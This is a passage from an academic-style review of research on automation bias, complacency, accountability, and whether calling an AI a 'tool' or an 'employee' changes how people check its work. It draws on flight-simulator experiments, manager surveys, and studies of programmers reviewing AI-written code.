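1. Acceptance falls as decision authority moves to the AI. The best support among the classic sources is an anecdote. Bainbridge knew of a plant where management had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She connects this to skill and status, which suggests that developers who are proud of their coding might resist agents more than suggestions. But Parasuraman and Riley thought use hard to predict, and disuse often has duller causes such as false alarms. The prediction also concerns choices that people actively make. Beyond the decision-making boundary silence counts as acceptance, so the share of merged changes could rise while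 everyone's willingness to accept them fell.

2. Over-reliance grows with the level of automation and with apparent reliability. Kaber and Endsley say that taking people out of the loop makes them complacent, and that this usually happens with highly reliable automation. Bainbridge says that operators won't monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. The claim about reliability is on firmer ground than the claim about levels, which Jamieson and Skraaning's criticism should make us doubt for complex work. A test also has to compare reliance with how good the output really was. If an assistant improves and developers check it less, that may be calibrated trust. This prediction pulls against the first one, since people may be reluctant to hand over authority and then, once they have done so, approve nearly everything.

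3. Answering for the outcome reduces over-reliance. The scales have no place for accountability, so this has to come from elsewhere. Someone who expects a manager or client to question her has a reason to check first, and Parasuraman and Riley do list risk among the influences on use. Yet Bainbridge's account implies a limit. She describes monitoring as very boring and very responsible at once, with no opportunity to acquire or maintain the abilities that the responsibility requires. If even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a quiet display, threatening them with consequences won't help. Accountability should therefore reduce over-reliance only where verification cost is low enough for people to check, and elsewhere it may just determine who takes the blame.

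4. A role name has no effect once authority is fixed. Someone who took the scales as a complete account would expect this, since they leave names out. Lee and See give reasons to expect otherwise. They cite research showing that people respond socially to computers, and that they more readily accept software whose apparent personality resembles their own. They also note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the role. "Teammate" might borrow some of that trust for an LLM that has no such institutions behind it. An effect of the name alone, with the same output and the same authority, would therefore count against the scales as a full explanation and in favour of Lee and See's more social one.

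## Laboratory experiments on automation before LLMs

Laboratory experiments have long tested two of these predictions: that people over-rely on automation as it takes on more and seems more reliable, and that being accountable for the outcome makes them check it. In a typical experiment, someone runs a simulated cockpit or control room with an automated aid, and the experimenters make the aid fail at moments they chose in advance, so they know exactly which of its outputs a careful person would have rejected. Researchers rarely know this about a merged pull request. Most participants, however, were students who had only just learned the task.

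### Missing what the machine misses

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they call the first empirical evidence that complacency about automation harms performance. Forty people flew a PC flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

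After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so complacency did not require highly reliable automation. In a further test where monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. They were evidently able to monitor it, but stopped when they also had to attend to steering and fuel. A developer who approves an agent's changes between meetings and her own coding is closer to the people who had several tasks than to those who only monitored.

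Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, asked whether a decision aid causes errors that people would not make without one. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes the method. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, each lasting just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered a red zone, 100 events in all. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid was imperfect but that the map and gauges were always right.

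The aid failed on 12 events. On six, it gave no alert, and a student who then did nothing made an omission error. On the other six, it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted, and a student who followed it made a commission error. Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one aided student followed none.

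Yet the aided students did better overall. The table shows average numbers of correct responses. Its middle row is the last row minus the first.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **88 events on which the aid was right** | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| **12 events on which the aid failed** | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| **All 100 events** | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka and colleagues' finding that people without the aid outperformed those who had it applies to the events where the aid failed. Across the whole task, people with the aid gained about eleven correct responses and lost about six. If an error on an event where the aid failed does twice the damage of an ordinary error, people are better off without the aid. That break-even point is rough, partly because any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, even a wrong one. A software team would need to make the same calculation, but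 can't do so from a count of accepted suggestions, which combines the good suggestions people kept with the bad ones they failed to catch.

The aided students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it had alerted them to 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. They still relied on it too much, which is a problem for attempts to fix over-reliance by calibrating trust.

Skitka also asked participants whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the map and gauges. Those who agreed more strongly made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. The 39 students answered this questionnaire after the task, so the correlations can't show whether the feeling or the errors came first. Someone who had followed the aid for an hour might well say afterwards that it had let them off-load responsibility. Still, this pattern would be expected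 if people check less once they feel that a machine has taken over the responsibility.

### More automation, harder falls

Skitka compared students who had an aid with students who did not. Researchers have to compare several degrees of automation to find out whether more of it does more harm. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) that three of them co-wrote in 2014. The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each with at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if the computer did more at a given stage of the work or took over a later stage.

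Few of the original experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysts ranked the systems within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by how well people did, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A value of +1 means that every step up in automation came with a better result, and −1 means that every step up came with a worse one. They counted results that were not statistically different as ties.

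More automation went with better routine performance (an average of +0.51 across 16 experiments) but worse performance after the automation broke down and people had to take over by hand (−0.34 across nine). Situation awareness, people's grasp of what the system is doing, also fell with more automation (−0.29). Workload tended to fall too, though the results varied a good deal between experiments. The meta-analysts call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

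They also looked for a point where the drawbacks of automation increase sharply, and proposed the step from automation that analyses information to automation that chooses what to do. Six experiments compared systems on either side of that step, with averages of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers' explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay familiar with the situation, so they can cope when the machine stops.

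This is plausible, but the −0.90 rests on very little evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysts co-authored each. It would be a mistake to base a policy for coding agents on that number.

If the jump is real, LLM assistants already reach it in chat, because they choose what the code does. In the theatre example, the LLM chose the sixty-second rule whether it offered code in a chat window or opened a pull request. Moving from chat to an agent crosses the action boundary, but the LLM was already making the choice, so the meta-analysis gives little reason to expect another jump there.

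The meta-analysis's measure of failure also fits code imperfectly. An LLM seldom breaks down and leaves the developer to carry on by hand. More often it produces something wrong that looks fine. The meta-analysis treated errors of omission and commission as signs of lost situation awareness, for which the evidence was more mixed. Awareness fell with more automation in five of eleven experiments, rose in two, and showed no relation in four.

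### Nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on professionals doing realistic work. In a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, licensed operators tested the system that relieves excess pressure, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled it no worse than the others, and their measured situation awareness improved as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to people who design complex systems.

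Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the aid itself stops working or gives bad advice. Here the valve broke while the procedure system kept working, and it is unsurprising if a working aid helps people deal with a broken valve.

They also objected that the awareness measure asked operators which plant readings mattered most, and someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. They pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. With eight crews in each condition, they added, it may also have been too small to detect a difference. They also noted that the operators' own ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did fit the lumberjack model, although Jamieson and Skraaning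 gave those ratings little weight.

The objection about the valve seems to rule out using this experiment to reject the lumberjack effect. But it doesn't show that the effect holds for professionals, and there is hardly any other evidence about them. In their earlier critique of levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning listed the experiments in the meta-analysis that had used anyone other than students. One, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown and found no relation with the degree of automation. In routine work, airline pilots did better with more automation, while military personnel who planned routes for drones did worse. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open for real work settings.

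Software engineers face both kinds of failure. When a full disk takes down a website and an agent helps an engineer search the logs, the aid is working and something else has failed. The nuclear experiment is mildly encouraging about that case. But it provides no evidence about whether a reviewer will notice when the aid itself fails, such as when an agent opens a pull request that discards legitimate payments.

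### Answering for accuracy or for speed

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used the simulated flight task again to test whether people make fewer of these errors when they expect to justify themselves. Different groups had to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, how quickly they responded, or how well they tracked the moving target. A comparison group had nothing to justify.

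Participants held accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed or tracking did not reduce these errors, so expecting to be questioned was not enough to make people check the aid.

The likely reason is that participants had limited attention in this task and gave it to whatever they expected questions about. A participant who will have to explain her wrong responses has a reason to check the gauge before she presses the button. One who will have to explain her slow responses has a reason to press it as soon as the aid signals. One who will have to explain her tracking has a reason to keep her eyes on the target and rely on the aid for everything else.

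Bovens's definition of accountability leaves open which conduct people have to justify. A manager who questions developers every week about how many changes they merged is holding them accountable in Bovens's full sense. If the flight result carries over to software, her questions give them no extra reason to look for errors in those changes, and may discourage them from looking. The prediction that accountability reduces over-reliance should therefore hold only when people have to answer for whether the output was right.

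*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) found only two published experiments that combined accountability with automation: the one from 2000 and *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017). In the 2017 experiment, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the experimenters had made accountable.

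Wilkins's count leaves out some earlier work, including an experiment with airline pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put the pilots through simulated flights in highly automated cockpits. Making some of them accountable to the experimenters had no significant effect on their performance. When the researchers reanalyzed the data, however, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, had also reported less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable.

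One explanation is that airline pilots already answer to their employer, regulators and passengers, so a few questions from a psychologist add little. The same might be true of professional developers, at least those whose names go on the changes. The result about felt accountability does not show that the feeling causes more checking, because the researchers did not assign it to anyone. Conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. A company therefore cannot assume that telling people they ought to feel responsible will make them check more.

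Wilkins then ran an experiment with no authority figure in the room. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in their own and the partner's scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. A single new question put to 40 people is a crude measure and could easily have missed a real difference. The result is still a useful warning for anyone studying developers, because people who expect questions may behave differently without being any better able to answer them.

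The student results also might not last in a workplace. Wilkins notes that most of these experiments were short, so nobody knows whether the effect of accountability wears off. A code reviewer is accountable every working day, and approving one more change soon becomes routine. Wilkins also cites a review of research on accountability between people, which found the largest benefits when people knew before making a decision that they would have to explain themselves, and when they did not know their audience. Developers usually know in advance that they will have to explain themselves, but they usually also know who will review their code, and often what that person lets through.

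### Experience, warnings and a second person

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that both affect experts as well as novices. Practice alone does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which occurs in teams as well as individuals. They attributed much of both problems to attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one, as steering and fuel management did in the 1993 simulation.

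Some training does reduce automation bias. In another experiment in her NASA report, Skitka gave 144 students one of three sets of instructions for the flight task. She told one group that they could check the aid against the map and gauges, and a second group that they must. A third group also had to check, and she told them that people tend to over-rely on such aids and make two specific kinds of error. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

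Teaching students about the bias reduced their commission errors, in which they followed a wrong instruction, from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. Telling them that they must check did not significantly reduce these errors, and the word on the screen made no difference. A tool that prints "AI can make mistakes, please check" under every answer resembles the instruction to check more than the lesson about the bias.

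None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The on-screen reminder could hardly have reduced them, because it appeared when the aid gave an instruction, and omission errors occur when the aid gives none. An automated code reviewer that attaches warnings to suspicious lines has the same limitation, because the warnings draw attention to those lines and away from the ones it missed.

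The same experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons while the co-pilot helped watch the display and worked through multiplication problems. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring. The pairs made as many errors as the students working alone. Skitka had considered beforehand that social loafing, the tendency of people to make less effort when they share a task, might cause this result.

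This matters for rules that require a second person to approve a change, such as GitHub's rule for Copilot's pull requests, because adding a person does not automatically add a check. But the co-pilots shared a screen with the pilot, saw the same alerts at the same moment and had arithmetic to do. A reviewer who reads the code alone and approves it under their own name is more independent. The experiment is a better model of two developers watching an agent together than of a proper code review.

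### What the simulators supplied

The flight task had a known failure state. A gauge was either in the red zone or not, and everyone agreed on how to respond. Some software errors, such as crashes, are like this. The theatre's sixty-second rule is different because the code does exactly what it is supposed to do, and only someone who knows how customers buy tickets would call it wrong. A reviewer without that knowledge wouldn't find the problem by spending more time on the code.

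The students could also check the aid just by looking at the map and gauges on the same screen, which the experimenters had told them were always accurate. A reviewer can't count on tests that the agent wrote, so she might have to trace the payment system herself or phone someone at the theatre to get an independent answer.

Feedback also came quickly. The students heard how they had done after each practice flight, and in the flights that counted, a neglected gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. Someone who approves a faulty payment rule may not hear about it until a customer complains the next week, and may never hear about it if the customers whose second orders disappear go elsewhere. She then has little chance to learn which of the agent's changes need a closer look.

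These experiments don't establish whether automation bias is worse in code review. It could be, because students followed most of the wrong instructions even when checking took a glance, and developers may need half an hour to check code. But the students were also steering with a joystick and had only seconds to respond. A developer has more time and may care more about the project than a student earning course credit cared about a simulated gauge.

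The benefit of accountability looks harder to extend to developers. A student held accountable for accuracy could immediately check the gauge. A developer accountable for forty files that an agent changed has no such gauge, though she can send the work back and ask for a smaller change, which the student could not do.

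## Experiments that call the same AI a tool or a teammate

The simulator experiments varied how reliable an aid was, how much it did and what its users were accountable for, but not what the aid was called. More recent experiments keep the work the same and change the description of who or what produced it. They bear on the prediction that a role name has no effect once decision authority is fixed, and on an older dispute about whether designers should try to make machines into teammates. Most participants were not developers. The main experiment recruited managers in human resources (HR) and finance, and others asked people to judge hypothetical mistakes at a bank or road accidents.

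### What a teammate is supposed to add

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues set out what a machine would have to do to be a team player. People who work together have an agreement, mostly unspoken, to support a common goal and to warn each other when they can no longer do their part. They must also be able to predict and redirect one another, and must keep checking that they understand the situation the same way. A coding agent that drops its announced plan and rewrites four other files would fail on predictability, even if the new code works. "Team player" here describes how a machine behaves, and an engineer could build all of this behaviour into something that everybody calls a tool.

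In *Can robots be teammates?* (2007), Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass doubted that the teammate model suited machines. They compared robots with the requirements for a good teammate identified in research on human teams. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them as team members.

Ben Shneiderman objected on different grounds in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale implies that a person loses control as the computer does more. Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a design can be high on both. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure by itself, but the photographer still decides what to photograph and when. He wants designers to build powerful tools like this that keep people in charge and responsible for the results.

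Klein and colleagues want machines that people can redirect, and Shneiderman wants machines that people can control, so they may disagree more about what to call a coding agent than about how to build it. The remaining dispute is whether the word "teammate" itself changes how people behave, for instance by making them check less or feel less responsible.

Business leaders assume that treating AI as an employee will make it feel less foreign to workers, or will show investors and customers how ambitious the company is, according to Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, who studied the practice for the consulting firm BCG. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, reports that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released products for managing teams of agents between April and June 2026 and advertise many of them as digital colleagues.

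### Identical documents from a tool, an AI employee and a person

Emma Wiles, who studies AI and work at Boston University, heard two HR executives say at a conference that treating AI agents like real employees raised productivity, according to The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026). She then ran a survey and an experiment with co-authors from BCG. The public version of their paper, *Putting AI on the Org Chart: Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, is dated 1 July 2026.

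Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* reports on a survey of 1,261 managers in HR or finance in North America or the European Union. Of these, 31% said they already framed AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what. One interviewee's company had an agent called Kevin, and when something went wrong, people asked why Kevin had made a mistake.

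*The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) describes an experiment in which managers all received the same five documents, such as job descriptions or budgets, containing planted errors. They had 20 minutes to review as many as possible. Some managers read that an AI tool they used had produced the work. Others read that it came from an employee who reported to them, either an AI called ALEX-3 or a human called Alex.

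Across all 813 managers in the analysis, the label made only a small difference to how many errors they caught, and that difference was not statistically significant.

According to the researchers' summary in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026), managers whose companies already had AI agents on their organizational charts caught 16% fewer errors when the work was labelled as coming from an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool". They also made 44% more requests for additional review and shifted accountability from themselves towards the AI system. Among the other managers, the researchers found little evidence that the label had any effect.

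*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Heil, 2026), a commentary by someone who works with Microsoft's Copilot, reports more details from a retitled version of the paper. The 44% increase was 22 percentage points, from a baseline of 50%. Managers assigned about 9 points less accountability to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI. In this version, the fall in errors caught is 17%.

### Where the 18% came from

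Many readers will have seen a different figure, 18%, with no mention of organisation charts. It comes from an article by the BCG researchers in *Harvard Business Review*. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a short notice about that article, reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, citing a study of more than 1,200 managers. O'Donnell also gives the 18% figure without the organisation-chart condition. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, gives no percentage for errors but also reports the effect as if it held for everyone.

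The 18% almost certainly describes the same subgroup, because BCG's notice also reports that personal accountability fell by 9 points and the AI's share rose by 8, the same figures Heil gives for the subgroup. People summarising the article probably left out the condition, since The State of Brand, a trade site, mentions it in its account of the findings.

Nobody has publicly explained why the article has 18% where the July paper has 16%. The researchers' April summary already had 16%, so the 18% isn't simply an early estimate that they later corrected. Small changes in which responses to include, or in the statistical model, often move an estimate by a point or two. The missing condition matters much more, because without it the finding reads as a warning that the word "employee" makes any manager careless, when the word had very little effect on most managers in the experiment.

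### How much weight the subgroup can bear

If 23% of the 813 managers worked at companies with AI on the chart, as in the full survey, the subgroup had about 187 people. An equal split among the three labels would put roughly 62 in each group, so the 16% would come from comparing about 125 managers. If each manager made a single decision about asking for more review, a rise from 50% to 72% would have a margin of error of about 17 points, so the real rise could be anywhere from about 5 to 39 points.

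The lack of an overall effect doesn't contradict the subgroup result. If the label reduced error catching by 16% for 23% of managers and did nothing to the rest, the average would fall by less than 4%, which could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size. But a sample can be divided in many ways, and some divisions will show a difference by chance. Heil notes that this was not the primary split the researchers had registered before the experiment, and that some of the estimates are noisy. We would learn much more from a second experiment that recruited only from companies with AI on the chart than from further analysis of this one.

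The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they couldn't randomly assign managers to companies. If the effect is real, it might arise because the chart gives the AI an official position, so that "AI employee" describes something these managers recognise. Or it might arise because companies that put agents on charts adopted AI early, and their managers have already seen hundreds of acceptable drafts. A manager at a company without such a chart may have read "ALEX-3, your direct report" as a slightly silly name for software and carried on as usual, without perceiving the AI in the role the researchers gave it.

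The conditions differed in more than the label. The manager used the tool herself, so the draft was partly her own work, whereas ALEX-3 had a name and a boss and did the work for her. A developer would recognise the difference between code she produced with an assistant and a pull request from an agent. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the word "employee" from the effect of thinking the task was delegated.

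### Checking less and asking for more review

Wiles explains the result by comparing AI to a spreadsheet. She told Dunham that people who find a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it, but that if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe Steve had made it. She also said managers tend to assume their organisation wouldn't have given them a bad AI employee.

The two explanations predict different things about requests for review. If managers trusted ALEX-3 because their company had chosen it, the kind of borrowed trust that Lee and See's theory allows for, they should have signed off more of its work without help. If they felt that the work wasn't theirs to answer for, they should have checked less and passed it on for review. They did pass it on more often, which favours the second explanation. Wiles agrees, saying that managers don't necessarily think the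 work is so good and just feel that it is "already not my job".

According to The Star, she also suggested that managers could blame mistakes on the technology team or on the executives who wanted AI employees. The accountability figures don't fit this very well. If managers were dividing a fixed total, nearly all of the 9 points they took from themselves went to the AI, leaving about one point for everyone else. In Bovens's terms, they moved that accountability to something that can't be an actor. Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, made much the same point to Rogelberg, saying that nobody can hire or fire an AI or give it a performance review.

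Still, these figures measure only what managers felt. An employer may hold a manager fully accountable for a budget she thought was ALEX-3's responsibility, even if she had the authority to check it and checked it less carefully because of how someone had labeled ALEX-3.

Asking for another review is sometimes a sign of caution. According to the paper, as quoted by Heil, the request also creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone, and may reduce her share of the blame. Krass reports that 98% of managers in the control group asked for an additional review when told it would cost nothing, but 45% did when told it would be costly. On a software project, adding a colleague's name to a pull request takes almost no effort for the person asking, while the colleague does the extra work.

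The researchers did not observe what later reviewers did, so nobody knows whether the extra reviews made up for the weaker checking. A example with invented numbers shows that they could. Suppose a manager catches 50% of the errors in a tool's drafts and 42% of those in an AI employee's drafts, which is 16% fewer. She sends 50% of the tool's drafts and 72% of the AI employee's to a second reviewer. If second reviewers catch half of the remaining errors in the drafts they see, about 62.5% of all errors are caught for the tool and 62.9% for the AI employee, but the AI employee's drafts take many more reviews to reach that level. If the second reviewer also checks less carefully on seeing ALEX-3's name and catches only 42% of the remaining errors, the total for the AI employee drops to about 59.5%. Skitka's experiment is a reason to take this last case seriously, because pairs in it made as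 many errors as people working alone.

The experiment offers weaker evidence about acceptance, because a request for another review is not a rejection and the managers knew that no real budget would be affected. Still, a manager who asks for another review has not yet let the document take effect, so in this subgroup the "employee" label seems to have made people less willing to accept work on their own authority. That agrees with the claim that people accept output more readily from a tool because they know who answers for it. The managers who saw the work as a tool's also found more of the errors, which the claim does not address.

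Calling AI an employee also did not make managers more comfortable with it. Rogelberg reports that managers assigned the AI employee did not express a stronger intention to adopt AI. They were 7% more worried that it would replace them and had 10% less trust in how AI would be deployed at work. She doesn't say whether these figures describe all participants or only managers with AI on the org chart.

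### When the partner is an AI, people blame the person

Four experiments with 1,801 people seem to point the opposite way. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked who people hold responsible when a team makes a harmful mistake and nobody can tell which member caused it. They expected that pairing a person with an AI would increase the person's share of the responsibility.

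All four experiments were set in a bank that processes loans. In the first, each participant imagined working in a team of two, with either an AI system or a human colleague. The team turned out to have discriminated against applicants. Both versions described the task identically, and neither gave any reason to blame one member more. Participants then rated responsibility from 0 to 100. Later experiments used other mistakes, including irresponsible lending and a simple filing error, and sometimes asked participants to judge somebody else instead of themselves.

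In every comparison, the person received more responsibility when the partner was an AI:

| Experiment | Whom participants judged | AI partner | Human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Discrimination** (302 people) | Themselves | 47.81 | 40.81 | 7.00 |
| **2. Serious harm** (602 people in both versions) | Someone else | 65.59 | 51.42 | 14.17 |
| **2. Minor harm** | Someone else | 64.96 | 53.83 | 11.13 |
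| **3. Irresponsible lending** (296 people) | Themselves | 58.85 | 48.49 | 10.36 |
| **4. Discrimination** (601 people in both versions) | Someone else | 64.10 | 55.08 | 9.02 |
| **4. Discrimination** | Themselves | 55.64 | 45.30 | 10.34 |

These effects range from small to fairly large relative to the variation in individual answers. In the first experiment, a random person from the AI group would give a higher rating than a random person from the human group about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. For the serious harm in the second experiment, the figure is about 69%. Both calculations assume that the ratings follow a bell curve. The first result would be weak evidence by itself, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister any of the experiments. Six comparisons in the same direction are stronger evidence, although they all come from one research group and involve the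 same imagined bank.

People usually take less blame for themselves than they would give someone else. In the fourth experiment, participants gave themselves 8 to 10 points less than they gave another person in the same position, whether the partner was a human or an AI. An AI partner raised both ratings by about the same amount. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so people judging themselves alongside an AI (55.64) gave about the same rating as people judging someone else alongside a human (55.08).

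Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. They argue that people see an AI as working within instructions and limits set by others, so they look for the person who could have questioned or overruled it. The second experiment supported this explanation. The third did not support the idea that working with an AI threatens people's sense of worth, and the fourth did not support the idea that people excuse AI because they think it has no mind. This is reasonable evidence about the mechanism, but it is weaker than the evidence for the effect if participants who saw the AI as less autonomous also differed in other ways that the researchers didn't control.

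Taking more responsibility is not always an improvement. The participants had no reason to think they had caused the harm, and they could not have prevented it in the scenario. A real loan officer who blamed herself under those conditions would help create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. If accountability requires knowledge and control, an accountability gap can exist even when people rate their own responsibility highly.

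### Calling it a tool doesn't keep it blameless

In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023), Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy tested whether people who regard a system as a mere tool leave all the responsibility with its user. They described a human driver helped by a warning system, which was AI-powered for some participants and not for others. Participants considered both versions tools, but they divided responsibility between the driver and the system only when it was AI-powered. They also gave the AI more credit when things went well than blame when things went badly.

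So a developer could sincerely call her assistant a tool and still feel that a bug was partly its fault. Interviews that record only what she calls it would miss this. But Longin and colleagues varied the technology rather than the word "tool", so their experiment shows that the word people choose doesn't reliably show whom they blame, not that the word has no influence.

### Three different comparisons

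Most of the apparent conflict between these findings disappears when we compare the studies' comparison groups. Managers shifted accountability to an AI employee, participants at the imaginary bank took more responsibility when they had an AI partner, and people judging a driver gave some of the responsibility to an AI tool.

| | Version with more of a "teammate", or more AI | Compared with | The person's share of responsibility |
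|---|---|---|---|
| **Wiles and co-authors** (managers with AI on the chart) | AI employee | AI tool | Lower |
| **Nyilasy and colleagues** | AI team member | Human team member | Higher |
| **Longin and colleagues** | AI-powered warning system | Warning system without AI | Shared with the system |

Someone might feel most responsible when using a tool, less so with an AI teammate, and least with a human teammate. The first and second rows would then both be correct. Nyilasy and colleagues can't show the effect of the word "teammate", because both of their versions had a team. The versions differed in who the other member was.

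One result from Wiles's experiment doesn't fit this ordering. Managers who believed that a human employee had written the documents checked more of the work themselves and asked for less additional review than managers who had the AI employee. Wiles attributes this to managers' assumption that a mistake by someone on their team is their own problem. But Alex, the employee in her experiment, was a subordinate, whereas the colleague at the bank was a fellow team member. Managers aren't responsible for a peer's work in the way they are for their staff's, so a human partner could increase or reduce a manager's sense of responsibility depending on who reports to whom.

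AI employees seem to combine the disadvantages of tools and human subordinates. In a passage published with a reprint of O'Donnell's article, the researchers describe them as "treated as delegated producers rather than tools, but not monitored like human subordinates". If perceived autonomy explains the bank results, putting AI on an organisation chart might produce this combination by making it look less like something that follows instructions, so that the manager no longer seems like the only one who could have decided otherwise. This link is speculative because neither group of researchers tested it, but it implies that the extra responsibility people feel when working with AI may shrink as agents work for longer without supervision.

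### Whether the name matters once authority is fixed

Of these experiments, Wiles's comes closest to testing the prediction that a role name has no effect once authority is fixed, because every manager had the same documents, time and power to correct errors or ask for help. Across the whole sample, the role name had no statistically significant effect. That is consistent with the prediction and makes a large overall effect unlikely, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero.

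If the subgroup result holds up, the prediction fails among managers whose organisations list AI on the organisation chart. They had the same authority over ALEX-3's drafts as over the tool's but used it differently. Levels of automation can't account for this difference, because a required approval is level 5 whoever wrote the draft. The result also doesn't fully support the view that names matter in themselves, because the name had its effect where an organisation had already given AI a position. A label on a product page may have much less effect than a year of meetings in which colleagues call an AI by name and discuss its mistakes.

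The results transfer to software only in part. A manager can find a wrong total in a budget by reading carefully, so what she catches depends largely on her effort. A reviewer with forty changed files might try hard and still miss the flaw, in which case calling the AI a tool or a teammate would hardly matter. The label should matter most for changes that a reviewer could check in ten minutes but is tempted not to. Developers' own descriptions of their assistants, and experiments that label code as AI-assisted, provide more direct evidence.

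Wiles advises giving every agent a named owner who answers for its mistakes. Her experiment didn't test this remedy, and the flight simulator results suggest it would help only if the owner had to answer for the accuracy of the agent's work, not just its speed.

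## Experiments with programmers and AI-written code

Unlike the managers who reviewed ALEX-3's budgets, who had no part in producing them, developers usually help produce the code their AI assistants write. They request it, steer it and often submit it under their own names. Experiments with programmers can therefore measure both how much developers know about the code they accept and how carefully they check it.

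### Willing to answer

Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026) compared three levels of AI autonomy in *Whose Code Is It?*. A coding assistant offered minimal help at the low level, made substantial suggestions at the medium level, and generated the complete code at the high level. Every participant experienced all three levels. Camargo (2026) reports in *It Is Not My Code Anymore* that this study had 30 participants.

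Participants felt less that they possessed the code with each increase in the AI's contribution. They identified with the code about as much at medium autonomy as at low, but substantially less at high autonomy. They felt less responsible at medium and high autonomy than at low, but always felt some responsibility. They attributed ownership and responsibility mostly to the human at low autonomy and mostly to the AI at high autonomy, with no clear answer at medium autonomy.

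What the programmers were willing to tell other people changed much less. As the AI did more, they became less comfortable telling technical reviewers that the code was theirs, but they stayed just as willing to describe how they had made it and to accept accountability for it in production.

These two sets of answers are compatible. An editor can accept accountability for a reporter's mistake without feeling that she wrote the article, and professional developers seem to treat production code similarly. This is mildly reassuring if the worry is that developers will blame their agents. However, a modest decline in accountability could easily go undetected in a sample of 30, and accepting accountability is easy when no manager or customer is waiting for an explanation. Seo and colleagues' levels also describe how much of the code the AI writes, not how much authority it has to make decisions.

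A developer can also be willing to answer for code without being able to explain and justify it, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires. If she approved the theatre's payment fix without asking why it uses sixty seconds, she can sincerely accept the blame but can't explain that choice to the manager.

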